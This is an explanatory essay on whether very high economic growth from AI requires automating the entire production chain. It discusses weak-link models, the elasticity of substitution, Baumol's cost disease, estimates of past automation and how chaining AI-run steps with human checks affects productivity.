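# Whether very high economic growth from AI requires automating the whole production chain

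## Growth rates, tasks and production chains

Economists and AI forecasters disagree about how much artificial intelligence could raise economic growth. Output per person in rich countries has grown by about 2 percent a year for more than a century. Some people who build or study AI expect 10, 15 or 30 percent a year once machines can do most human work. Many economists expect far less, largely because production combines many kinds of work. If machines speed up some of the work while people do the rest at the old pace, the work people do limits total output. In the strictest version of this argument, very high growth requires machines to do everything, from ploughing the field to repairing the delivery van.

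Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) puts US growth at roughly 2 percent a year for the past 150 years. Electrification, the combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet all arrived in that period, and none visibly changed the trend. All of them may have been needed just to keep growth at 2 percent, according to *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), Conversable Economist's commentary on Jones's article. Over a longer span, though, growth has not been constant. World growth clearly sped up with the Industrial Revolution, and in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), a review of the theory, Trammell and Korinek see no reason to insist that it cannot do so again.

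### What the growth rates mean

Growth compounds, so a few percentage points make a large difference within fifteen years.

| Growth per year | Time to double | Output after 15 years (today = 1) | Years at 2 percent to reach that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.3 | 15 |
| 5% | 14 years | 2.1 | 37 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 4.2 | 72 |
| 15% | 5.0 years | 8.1 | 106 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 | 199 |

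Double-digit growth means that output, adjusted for inflation, grows by at least 10 percent a year. In Clancy and Besiroglu's *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate between an economist and an AI researcher, Tamay Besiroglu cites China, Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea as past examples. Those economies were catching up and could adopt machines and methods that already existed elsewhere, which a country at the technological frontier cannot do.

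Explosive growth means growth of about 30 percent a year or more, roughly ten times the historical rate. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, applied that threshold to gross world product, the total output of all countries. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, defined it more exactly as world output in one year exceeding 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year, so a rebound from a disaster does not count. Some figures refer to total output and others to output per person. Their growth rates differ by the rate of population growth, which matters little when growth is 10 percent or more.

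Authors use different thresholds for explosive growth, so a probability means little unless the threshold is given. In the debate, Besiroglu and Matt Clancy both defined it as growth of about 20 percent a year for at least a decade. Assuming AI that can do most or all human tasks, Besiroglu gave it a 65 percent chance and Clancy gave it 10 to 20 percent. Clancy calculated that such growth would produce about 90 years of ordinary progress in ten years.

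Forecasts span the table's whole range and more. According to OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, speaks of growth of 10 to 15 percent a year, the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner of 30 percent or more, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas of economic doublings in the 2030s. At the other end, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that Aghion and Bunel reworked this estimate with other inputs and got 0.7 points.

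Some participants in the debate have bet on whether very fast growth will happen. In August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll and a partner staked $240,000 that US output per person will not grow by 15 percent within a single year, measured against its earlier peak, by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that it will. *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) sets out the terms. The fast-growth side profits on average only if the chance of such growth is above one in five, leaving aside what the money would be worth in such a boom.

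Growth theorists also use "explosion" for a mathematical result, the finite-time explosion, in which output becomes infinite at a definite date. Suppose output takes 35 years to double, then half as long to double again, then half as long as that, and so on. All the doublings fit into 70 years, at the end of which output is infinite. The first four take almost 66 of those years, with average annual growth rising from 2 percent in the first to 17 percent in the fourth. Growth first averages more than 30 percent in the fifth. No real economy can reach infinite output, so the equations must stop applying at some point before that date. Trammell and Korinek call a finite-time explosion a Type II growth explosion. In their Type I, the growth rate rises without limit but output stays finite at every date.

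A model in which growth eventually explodes can still imply decades of moderate growth first. In one simulation by Jones and Tonetti, AI makes the entire economy grow like the computer industry. Incomes become infinite around 2060, but Jones and Tonetti describe the process as notably slow.

### Why labour is the scarce input

An economy can turn part of this year's output into next year's machines, buildings and software. If output doubles, it can build twice as many. It can't increase its number of workers this way, because people take about two decades to grow up and, as Besiroglu notes in the debate with Clancy, biology limits population growth to a few percent a year however rich a country becomes. Erdil and Besiroglu call an input "accumulable" if reinvested output can increase its stock. Labour is probably the only key input today that is not accumulable, according to *Explosive Growth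 from AI*, a summary of their paper by Epoch AI, the research group where both worked on it.

Adding machines alone does not overcome a shortage of labour. A second oven adds little to a bakery with one baker, and a third adds less. Trammell and Korinek use this fact to explain the usual pattern of growth. Capital accumulates as output grows but labour does not, so labour limits growth, and the most profitable inventions tend to be those that let each worker produce more. Rich countries have raised what each worker can produce by about 2 percent a year since the Industrial Revolution.

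AI would change this if machines could do the baker's work in addition to the oven's, because spending could then multiply the workforce along with the equipment. Land and minerals would still be limited, but natural resources currently account for less than 5 percent of income, according to the figures Trammell and Korinek use. The argument about AI and growth therefore depends first on how much labour machines can replace.

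### From a task to a production chain

A task is one kind of work in production, done by people or machines. Producing and selling a loaf of bread involves tilling the soil, threshing the grain, mixing the dough, loading the oven and billing the shop. Each is a task, and it remains the same task when the method changes. Jones and Tonetti give the example of tilling, which farmers did first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a GPS-guided tractor. Cognitive tasks are those a person can do through a computer, such as ordering flour or setting prices. Physical tasks need people or equipment on site.

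A workflow is a sequence of tasks that produces one product or service. In the bakery, someone orders flour, mixes dough, lets it rise, shapes it, bakes it, checks the loaves and packs them. The bakery itself is a firm, which owns or rents equipment, employs people, and buys from and sells to others. It runs several workflows at once because it must also keep accounts, hire staff and pass hygiene inspections.

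The production chain consists of all the workflows from raw materials to finished product, across every firm involved. For bread, these firms include the farm, the mill, the bakery, the haulier and the shop, and their suppliers of fertiliser, diesel, packaging and electricity. Governments record what each industry buys from the others in input-output tables. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, an online series on how fast an economy without human labour could grow, takes its estimates from such tables.

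Full automation means that machines do every task in whatever unit is being discussed. A bakery where nobody works is fully automated, but its bread still depends on a farmer, a lorry driver and the mechanic who repairs the oven, so the production chain is only partially automated.

A closed production chain makes all the machines it runs on, so it can grow without human labour. The bread chain is far from closed, because its ovens, tractors and lorries come from outside. Closing it would mean adding the oven factory, the steelworks, the plant that makes the electronic controls, and the makers of the equipment in all those places, and then automating every task in them. The result would be a system that mainly serves to reproduce itself, with bread as a minor product.

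### How easily one task makes up for another

How much one slow task holds back growth depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Economists define it so that if one input becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another, buyers use σ percent more of it relative to the other. When σ is zero, buyers keep using the two in the same ratio. The appendix to Trammell and Korinek gives the examples of left and right shoes, and bicycle frames and wheels. When σ is very large, a small difference in price sends nearly all buyers to the cheaper input.

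Suppose bread needs only two equally weighted tasks, mixing and baking. A machine makes mixing a hundred times more plentiful, while baking is unchanged. With σ at zero, the bakery sells no more bread than before and the extra dough goes to waste. With σ at 0.5, better mixing can make up for a little baking, perhaps because fewer loaves fail. Output almost doubles, but more mixing can never take it past double. With σ at 1, output rises tenfold, and if mixing could fully replace baking, it would rise about fiftyfold.

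The dividing line is an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 1. Below it, producers need every task, and total output stays finite even if the supply of some tasks is infinite. A task whose low output limits the total in this way is called a weak link.

A machine can completely replace workers at one task while output still depends on workers at the next. A dough mixer can take over all the mixing in a bakery, for example, but the amount of bread still depends on the people who bake it. In Jones and Tonetti's model, people and machines are perfect substitutes within a task, each with its own productivity, but the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is well below 1. Evidence that AI replaces people at many tasks is therefore not enough to determine how much total output will rise.

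### Three versions of the claim

An early, informal version of the claim appeared in a 2020 online discussion about what, short of AI with general human abilities, could make the world economy double in less than eight years, or grow by about 9 percent a year. One participant recalled the economist Robin Hanson arguing that fully automated manufacturing could do it if machines also built the factories. The questioner doubted this because machines had probably taken over 90 percent of the industrial jobs of fifty years earlier, and growth had not come close to doubling.

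The answer rested on arithmetic. If machines do 90 percent of the work, each unit of output needs only a tenth as much human labour, so each worker can support about ten times as much output. Because manufacturing is only part of the economy, total output per person rises just a few times over. If people leave the process completely, that limit disappears, and only resources constrain factories that build factories. The questioner accepted the arithmetic but still doubted that people would leave the process entirely before AI had general abilities, since some of the work requires new plans and constant adaptation.

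The tenfold figure depends on displaced workers being able to move to the remaining tasks and on there being enough machines to do the automated ones. It also describes a rise in the level of output, so the growth rate depends on how long the rise takes. A tenfold rise over a century is 2.3 percent a year, which is close to past growth. Over fifteen years it is about 17 percent a year, and over a little under nine years it is 30 percent.

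People who say that very high growth requires full automation may mean any of three things. The strongest version is that machines must do every task in the economy. Jones and Tonetti come closest to this version. In their simulations, growth speeds up for decades but explodes, with income becoming infinite at a finite date, only once machines have taken over the last weak links. An economy could grow by 10 or even 30 percent a year without income ever becoming infinite, so their finding does not show that double-digit growth requires automating every task.

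A narrower version of the claim requires full automation only within one closed production chain. People could still teach and cut hair while machines made more machines. Trammell and Korinek show that the stock of machines can then grow rapidly even if consumer goods still need human labour. If σ is below 1 in making those goods, consumption remains limited by what workers can do. Whether such an economy counts as fast-growing depends partly on how much of its output is machines.

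The weakest version of the claim is that full automation is necessary only for very high growth that lasts. Automating most tasks may be enough for a limited period of such growth. Besiroglu argues that output could rise tenfold to a hundredfold even if AI only ever learned three quarters of all tasks, and that growth would be explosive if this took decades rather than a century. In simulations in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20 percent a year with only 30 percent of tasks automated, and it passes 30 percent a year somewhere between 50 and 70 percent automation.

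Clancy objects that when machines took over unloading ships, much assembly-line work and calculation by hand, the workers moved to other jobs and the growth rate did not change. He illustrates this with an economy in which machines take over 1 percent of research tasks each year while every remaining task becomes 1 percent harder, so progress holds steady. He accepts that much faster automation would raise the growth rate, even if people still did some tasks. Besiroglu expects automation to be that fast because one AI system could take over many kinds of work at once and investment can expand computing power far faster than a workforce. Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks", from licensing rules to the time a crop needs to grow, to keep automation slow.

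## Why one task left to people can limit total output

The simplest estimate of AI's effect on output multiplies the share of the economy's costs that AI affects by the fraction of those costs that it saves. If mixing dough makes up 10 percent of a bakery's costs and a machine halves the cost of mixing, the bakery saves 5 percent of its costs and can make about 5 percent more bread with the same resources. Hulten's theorem (1978) extends this calculation to a whole economy, as long as the savings are small and the economy uses its resources efficiently. The gain is a rise in total factor productivity, the amount of output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

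### Task accounting

In 2024, Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. He multiplied the share of tasks done with AI by the average cost saving per task. He started from a finding that AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks and assumed that firms would find it worthwhile to use AI on 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. Experiments with AI tools suggested that AI saves 27 percent of a task's labour cost, or 14.4 percent of its total cost including equipment. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives a productivity gain of 0.66 percent over the decade.

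Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel kept the formula but expected AI to be able to do more tasks and firms to find more of them worth automating. Their estimate of 0.7 points a year was the middle of a range from 0.07 to 1.24. Small disagreements about the inputs can produce a tenfold gap between estimates, because the formula multiplies the share of tasks AI can do, the share of those worth automating and the saving on each. Making all three 2.2 times as large makes the result more than ten times as large.

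*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, uses the same accounting for three scenarios to 2030, without assigning them probabilities. It multiplies labour's share of income, 60 percent, by the share of labour tasks AI affects, the share of that work people actually do with AI or hand to it, and the cost saving, measured in logarithms.

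| Scenario for 2030 | Labour tasks AI affects | Share of that work using AI | Log cost saving (fall in cost) | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 20% | 20% | 0.30 (26%) | 0.7% |
| Substantial | 30% | 40% | 0.45 (36%) | 3.2% |
| Extreme | 50% | 60% | 0.80 (55%) | 14% |

For the substantial scenario, the exact solution of their model is 2.9 percent, so the shortcut is off by about a tenth. The shortcut is less reliable for larger savings because it holds each task's share of costs at its present level, and those shares change once some tasks become very cheap. How they change depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

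### The weak-link model

*Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development* (Jones, 2010) used the saying that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link to help explain why the richest countries had more than fifty times the income of the poorest. The idea is close to Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the rubber seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. Kremer's theory concerns the quality of each step in production, while the growth models apply the idea to quantities.

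They combine tasks with a CES production function, short for constant elasticity of substitution. With two groups of tasks it is:

Y = (aM^r + bH^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is total output, M is the output of the tasks machines take over, H is the output of the tasks left to people, and a and b are weights. When σ is below 1, r is negative, so M^r shrinks toward zero as M grows without limit. The term containing H doesn't shrink, so total output stays below a finite limit.

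When σ is 0.5, r is −1 and the function becomes Y = 1/(a/M + b/H). A hundredfold rise in mixing therefore raises the bakery's output from 1 to 1/(0.005 + 0.5), or 1.98, just under the ceiling of 1/0.5, or 2. When σ is 0.3, the ceiling falls to 1.35.

The weights are hard to observe, but economists can measure what each group of tasks costs. Jones and Tonetti use this to turn the model into a formula for the gain. In competitive markets, the human tasks' share of costs equals b(H/Y)^r. If s is the machine tasks' share, then:

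1 − s = b(H/Y)^r

Now let M become infinite while H stays the same. The machine term disappears, and the new level of output is Y′ = b^(1/r)H. Raising both sides of the cost-share equation to the power 1/r gives (1 − s)^(1/r) = b^(1/r)H/Y, which is Y′/Y. Since 1/r equals −σ/(1 − σ), the gain is:

Y′/Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The gain therefore depends on only two numbers, the cost share of the tasks that become infinitely productive and σ.

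Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to software, which makes up about 2 percent of US GDP. With σ at 0.5, infinitely productive software would make the country 2 percent richer, and with σ at 0.3 less than 1 percent richer. They then turn to cognitive work. Labour receives about two thirds of GDP, and they suppose that half of that pays for work a person could do remotely through a computer. If AI made this third of the economy infinitely productive, σ = 0.3 would give a gain of 1.5^(0.3/0.7), or 19 percent. (Their March 2026 draft puts it at 18.)

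| σ | Gain from infinite software (2% of GDP) | Gain from infinite cognitive work (1/3 of GDP) | Cost share that must become infinitely productive for a 2.6-fold rise in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% | 98% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 61% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% | 27% |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | any |

The last column shows how much of the economy would have to become infinitely productive for output to rise 2.6-fold, the equivalent of ten years of growth at 10 percent a year. With σ at 0.3, reaching that level from this source alone would require 89 percent of the economy. With σ at 0.75, making cognitive work infinitely productive would be more than enough. Spread over ten years, a one-off gain of 19 percent adds a little under 2 percentage points a year to growth, and one of 238 percent adds about 13.

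In this model, a few tasks left to people can limit total output. If machines become infinitely productive at 95 percent of tasks but never learn the other 5 percent, output rises by a factor of 20^(σ/(1 − σ)), which is 20 with σ at 0.5 but only 3.6 with σ at 0.3. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people will probably still do some tasks for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night.

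By July 2026 the assumed σ had fallen further. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a critique of the paper, reports it as 0.2. The published version of Jones's essay is consistent with that value. According to Conversable Economist, the essay estimates that replacing all cognitive labour, which it takes to be half of the economy's inputs, would raise GDP by 19 percent. The formula gives 19 percent when σ is 0.2, but 35 percent when σ is 0.3.

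### Where the displaced workers go

The formula holds the output of the remaining tasks fixed, in effect assuming that people whose work AI takes over contribute nothing elsewhere. This lowers the result considerably. For example, a baker who works alone might spend a third of the day mixing dough. A machine that mixes instantly would free that time for baking. If the oven has room, the baker could sell 50% more loaves, even if σ is zero.

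The same correction applies to the example of cognitive work. If the displaced workers move to the remaining labour tasks and do them as well as the people already there, human output of those tasks doubles. With the stock of machines and buildings unchanged, total output then rises by 48 percent instead of 19 percent when σ is 0.3, and by 100 percent instead of 50 percent when σ is 0.5.

*GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, can assume either that workers move freely between tasks or that they don't move at all. The default is free movement, which weakens the bottlenecks and, according to the paper, may lead the model to overstate the pace of AI's economic impact. With no movement, the bottlenecks are as tight as they can be. Real economies fall somewhere between the two. Korinek and colleagues point out that a software engineer may find it hard to become an electrician,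 so the first years after a wave of automation probably look more like the case with no movement. As workers retrain, the economy can achieve more of the larger gain that free movement allows.

### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol explained why some services keep getting more expensive as a country grows richer, an effect now called Baumol's cost disease. Playing a Beethoven string quartet takes four people as long today as it did in his time. But their pay has to keep up with pay in other jobs, or they would leave, so concerts become more expensive relative to factory goods. When σ is below 1, buyers don't cut back on the slow-improving work enough to offset its higher price, so a growing share of spending goes to it.

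Automated tasks therefore matter less to growth as they improve. Overall productivity growth is roughly an average of the improvement in each task, weighted by its share of costs, and the fastest-improving tasks lose share. In the bakery with σ at 0.5, a hundredfold rise in mixing cuts its share of costs from half to about 1 percent. Doubling the amount of mixing after that raises bread output by only half a percent.

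Jones and Tonetti find this pattern in US data on computers. A chip now carries about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Computers' share of private business income rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent in the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Computer prices fell faster than computer use grew. People still had to do some of the work. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* gives the example of matrix inversion, which a computer can do very quickly, but only after someone decides which matrix to invert.

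Computers' share of income reflects two effects. Cheaper computing lowers the share when σ is below 1, while using computers for new tasks raises it. The effect of new uses was probably stronger in the late 1990s, and the price effect has been stronger since. A falling share is therefore good evidence that σ is below 1 for computing, though it doesn't show how far below.

With AI, the same two effects determine how much income goes to workers. In the substantial scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the first-order equations imply that automation lowers labour's 60 percent share of income by about 4 percentage points, while higher spending on the work people still do raises it by a little over 1 point. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), a theoretical paper in which machines improve as they collect data, also finds that the spread of automation to new tasks can outweigh the Baumol effect, raising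 capital's share of income. Weak links raise the value of the work people keep, but they don't guarantee workers a growing share of income as machines take over more tasks.

### How much past growth came from automation

If weak links limit growth, improving machines at tasks that are already automated should do little for the economy, and most growth should come from automating more tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate how much productivity would have grown in the United States if machines had kept improving after 1950 but no more tasks had been automated. In private business, at least 87 percent of the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened.

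Their reasoning starts with the moment a firm replaces a worker with a machine. In their model, the firm switches when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The savings come later, because the machine keeps improving and the worker barely does. Annual productivity growth is then the sum of two parts:

improvement common to all tasks + capital share × extra speed at which machines improve

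For private business, estimated growth is −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2 percent a year. Nearly all of it came from machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, spending would have moved to the tasks people did. The capital share would have fallen almost to zero by 2023, compared with an actual 42 percent, and machines' faster improvement would have added almost nothing to growth.

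Official statistics cover output, wages and the capital share, but not how many tasks machines do. Jones and Tonetti estimated that number using Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches for material and compiles reports. For each industry, the language model first listed tasks that production requires and a person could in principle do. It then rated each task in each decade as automated or not, or gave a percentage if machines did part of it. Jones and Tonetti used the average rating as the share of the industry's tasks that were automated. In private business as a whole, machines did about a third of the tasks in 1950, and since then they have taken over roughly 2 percent of the remaining tasks each year.

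The method also requires an assumption about which tasks machines take over first, and Jones and Tonetti assume that these are, on average, the ones with high labour costs. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines. People evolved over millions of years to walk and see but not to do long calculations, so calculation is expensive to do by hand and was automated early.

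The results depend on the industry and the assumed σ. The table shows the smallest share of productivity growth that each industry would have lost.

| Industry and year in which automation stops | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private business, 1950 | 57% | 87% | 134% |
| Agriculture, 1950 | 22% | 28% | 39% |
| Motor vehicles, 1987 | 48% | 57% | 74% |
| Retail trade, 1987 | 37% | 50% | 73% |
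| Software, 1987 | 25% | 50% | 95% |
| Computers, 1987 | 14% | 20% | 30% |

A figure above 100 percent means productivity would have fallen. Most figures for single industries are lower because automation stops in 1987 in most of those industries, leaving less time for losses to build up. The loss also grows as σ rises, so a large loss is not evidence that σ is low. Jones and Tonetti assume a value for σ and work out the history that follows from it.

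The automation ratings matter even more. If the true pace of automation was half the language model's figure, the estimated advantage of machines over people in private business drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Improvement common to all tasks then accounts for 1.1 percentage points of the 1.2 percent annual growth. Jones and Tonetti give no figure for lost growth in this case, and with such a small advantage their method can't show that stopping automation would have reduced growth much.

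In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their own results. That draft put the loss at essentially all productivity growth since 1950, while the March draft gives the 87 percent figure. A summary of a talk they gave in February, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributes around half of past economic growth to automation. The conclusion that automating new tasks was a major source of growth is safer than any one of these percentages.

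Even under that conclusion, the speed of automation matters. If growth comes from moving tasks to machines, AI that moves them much faster than 2 percent a year should raise growth. Bayesian Investor expects this, arguing that systems able to apply what they learn from one task to another have broken with the historical trend, and that Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, are too old to show the change.

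### The evidence on σ

Nobody has measured σ across all the tasks in an economy. Jones and Tonetti infer it from studies of how easily capital as a whole replaces labour. When wages rise, firms can rely more on the tasks their machines already do, and they can also give machines new tasks. The measured elasticity between capital and labour includes both responses, while σ includes only the first, so σ should be lower.

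Oberfield and Raval estimate the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at 0.5 to 0.7, and Young estimates it at 0.4 to 0.5. A 2022 meta-analysis by Gechert and colleagues argues for an average of 0.3. If that average is right and is also an upper limit for σ, then 0.2 is a reasonable choice for σ.

Erdil and Besiroglu draw a different conclusion from similar research. They cite a review by Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke that gives a plausible US range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity between capital and labour. In their own model, σ would have to be below about one third to block massive increases in output from partial automation, and they think such values may be implausibly low. The gain formula is extremely sensitive to σ across the cited range, with infinitely productive cognitive work raising output by 39 percent at 0.45 and fifteenfold at 0.87. The weakness in their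 argument is that they use the elasticity between capital and labour to judge the elasticity between tasks. If the capital-labour elasticity is only an upper limit for the task elasticity, their range doesn't rule out a task elasticity of 0.3 or 0.2.

Studies of occupations give higher and more varied figures for σ. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, which goes back to Anders Humlum's estimate for three broad groups of occupations. They acknowledge that estimates range from below 1 to above 1, and cite Burstein, Morales and Vogel as an example of research on occupations. Charles Jones co-wrote both this paper and the one with Tonetti, so he used σ values of 0.5 and 0.3 in the same year. For cognitive work, a σ of 0.5 gives a gain of 50 percent, compared with 19 percent for a σ of 0.3.

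The estimates may differ partly because the studies count different things as inputs. Whole products can often replace one another, as when a household buys fewer restaurant meals and more films. The steps in making one product are harder to substitute, since extra mixing can't replace baking when making bread. A value of σ estimated for broad occupations may therefore be too high for the narrow tasks in the weak-link model.

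Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between remote work and all other work is well above 1. If so, a large enough supply of AI remote workers could raise output enormously without any robots. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* replies that today's economy-wide elasticity can't show whether a bottleneck exists. For example, a company can replace many site visits with video calls, so remote and on-site work look like good substitutes. But some visits, such as those to repair a broken pump, can't be done remotely. While there are enough repairers, nobody notices that they are indispensable. Repairers would limit output only after remote work had grown many times over.

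The same difficulty affects every estimate of σ, including the low ones. Researchers observe how firms respond to modest changes in wages or machine prices, but the gain formula assumes that part of the economy becomes infinitely productive. Firms facing a change that large might redesign their products to avoid the scarce tasks, which would make the effective σ higher than past estimates. They might also find needs that no redesign can remove, which would make it lower.

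Bayesian Investor expects the debate over σ to become much less important, arguing that a low σ holds back growth in Jones and Tonetti's model because people, who improve slowly, do the scarce tasks. If general-purpose robots could do those tasks too, the remaining weak links would be things like energy supply, which investment can expand. This is a good argument about an economy where machines can do every task that growth requires. But as long as even a few of those tasks still need people, σ determines how much the rest of the economy can gain from AI.

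## Why automating a firm differs from automating its tasks

The weak-link formula assumes that the tasks left to people stay the same as machines take over the others. But each step in a workflow uses what the previous one produced, so automating one step changes the work on either side of it. Someone has to pass the work to the machine, take it back and check it for mistakes. A firm avoids much of this extra work once machines do many consecutive steps, and all of it once they do the whole workflow. Adding up the gains from automating each task separately leaves out this saving.

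### Ten steps and one person

Suppose making one unit of a product takes ten steps, and each step takes a person one hour. If machines learn to do nine of the steps, counting tasks suggests that a unit should need only one hour of human work, a tenfold improvement.

But a person still has to give the machine its instructions and check the result. If this takes 15 minutes per automated step, it adds 2.25 hours over the nine steps. With the remaining hour of work by hand, a unit needs 3.25 hours, so output per worker rises only about threefold. If the machines can do all nine steps in one run, with one set of instructions and one check at the end, a unit needs 1.25 hours and output per worker rises eightfold. The machines have the same abilities in both cases, and only the number of handovers differs.

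Machines can do their nine steps in one unbroken run only if the human step comes first or last. If the human step comes fifth, machines do four steps before it and five after it. Each run then needs its own check, and a unit takes 1.5 hours.

The person also limits output. Someone who works eight hours a day and spends 1.25 hours on each unit can finish 6.4 units a day, however many machines the firm buys. To make more, the firm has to hire more people. With no person in the workflow, only the number of machines limits output.

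### How errors multiply

A single check at the end saves time only if most runs succeed. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, gave the standard account of how mistakes add up in production. A product passes through n tasks, and q is the share of its maximum value that it keeps, on average, after each one. A q of 0.95 can describe a worker who ruins one product in twenty, or one who always takes 5 percent off the value. Expected output is:

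E(y) = k^a × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × nB

Here k is capital, a measures how much extra capital adds, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital and no mistakes. With ten tasks at 95 percent each, output is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent, of what it would be without mistakes. At 99 percent each, it is about 90 percent, and reaching 95 percent overall requires about 99.5 percent on every task.

In this model, more workers can't make up for poor work, just as two mediocre chefs can't replace a good one. Doing one task well is also worth more when the other tasks are done well. Raising the quality of one of ten tasks from 50 to 95 percent adds 45 percentage points to the final result if the other nine are perfect, but only 28 if they are each at 95 percent. Kremer used this to explain why the best workers end up in the same firms. It also means that a very reliable machine is worth most when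 the rest of the workflow is already reliable.

Mistakes do less damage if someone catches them early. Kremer gives the example of Rembrandt's workshop, where assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands only if the assistants' work was acceptable. A firm that automates a workflow has to decide how often people should check the machine's work, because checking more often takes more human time but checking rarely lets mistakes carry into later steps.

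Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, analyse this choice for AI. Every unit needs every step, so the elasticity of substitution between steps is zero. AI attempts a run of steps, a person spends time t on instructions and on checking the end result, and the AI starts again if the result is wrong. If mistakes at different steps are independent, the expected human time for the run is:

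t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₘ)

where m is the number of steps in the run. Applied to the ten-step workflow, the formula gives these human hours per unit, including the one step still done by hand:

| Machine success rate at each step | Nine separate checks | Three runs of three steps | One run of nine steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.25 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| 95% | 3.37 | 1.87 | 1.40 |
| 80% | 3.81 | 2.46 | 2.86 |
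| 60% | 4.75 | 4.47 | 25.8 |

When each step succeeds 95 percent of the time, running all nine steps before checking is still clearly best. At 80 percent, the firm does better by checking after every third step. At 60 percent, the nine-step run fails 99 times in 100, and checking all the failures takes longer than doing the whole job by hand. More reliable machines therefore save time both by needing fewer repeats and by making longer runs worthwhile.

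The formula assumes that a check catches every mistake and that checking nine steps of work takes no longer than checking one. Demirer and colleagues point out that longer runs are still worthwhile if checks get somewhat longer, as long as each added step requires less extra checking time than the step would take on its own.

Checking AI's work can use up most of the time it saves. In an interview with the investment firm William Blair, the economist Luis Garicano describes a complicated analysis that used to take 20 hours. AI now produces a result in half an hour, but understanding and verifying it may take another 19 hours, which would leave a saving of only half an hour. Garicano worries that people will skip the 19 hours and hand in work they haven't properly examined.

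Averages can hide a similar problem. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), a paper on automating reviews inside organisations, warns that a high success rate on routine cases doesn't show how much work the other cases take. If machines handle 90 percent of cases, but the remaining 10 percent took up 40 percent of staff hours before automation, the firm saves at most 60 percent of those hours.

### Why machines may take over steps that people do better

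A human step in the middle of an automated run breaks the run and adds a check. Firms may therefore give a machine a step that a person does better. Demirer and colleagues show this with three steps, measured in units of human time:

| Step | Time by hand | Human time per machine attempt | Machine success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If each step is assigned separately, the first two take less human time when done by hand, and only the third takes less when done by machine. The total is 25 + 6 + 4/0.9, or 35.4 units of human time. If the machine does all three in one run and a person checks only the end result, the total falls to 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6. The run fails about three times in four, but each attempt takes only 4 units of human time, and nobody has to spend 25 on the first step. So people may stop doing a task even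 if they remain better at it than machines.

The order of the steps matters too. In another of the paper's examples, two steps suit AI fairly well and two suit it badly. When the two kinds alternate, the quickest arrangement uses no AI and takes 28 units of time. When the two suitable steps are next to each other, AI does both in one run and the total falls to 24.2.

Demirer and colleagues looked for this pattern by combining data on what people use AI for with business processes whose steps practitioners had documented in order. The steps AI does are next to each other far more often than they would be by chance. Among similar steps, AI is also more likely to do those in workflows where it does the neighbouring steps. And when two workflows have the same share of steps suitable for AI, the one where those steps are more scattered uses AI less. These are correlations from an early stage of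 adoption. For ordinary occupations, a language model supplied the order of the tasks, though its orderings agreed substantially with logs of real work.

### Jobs that are hard to split

Automating a task can also make a worker worse at the remaining tasks. Philip Trammell's *Workflows and Automation* starts from the observation that firms usually hire people for whole jobs rather than buying labour task by task. One reason may be that doing one task makes a person better at related ones.

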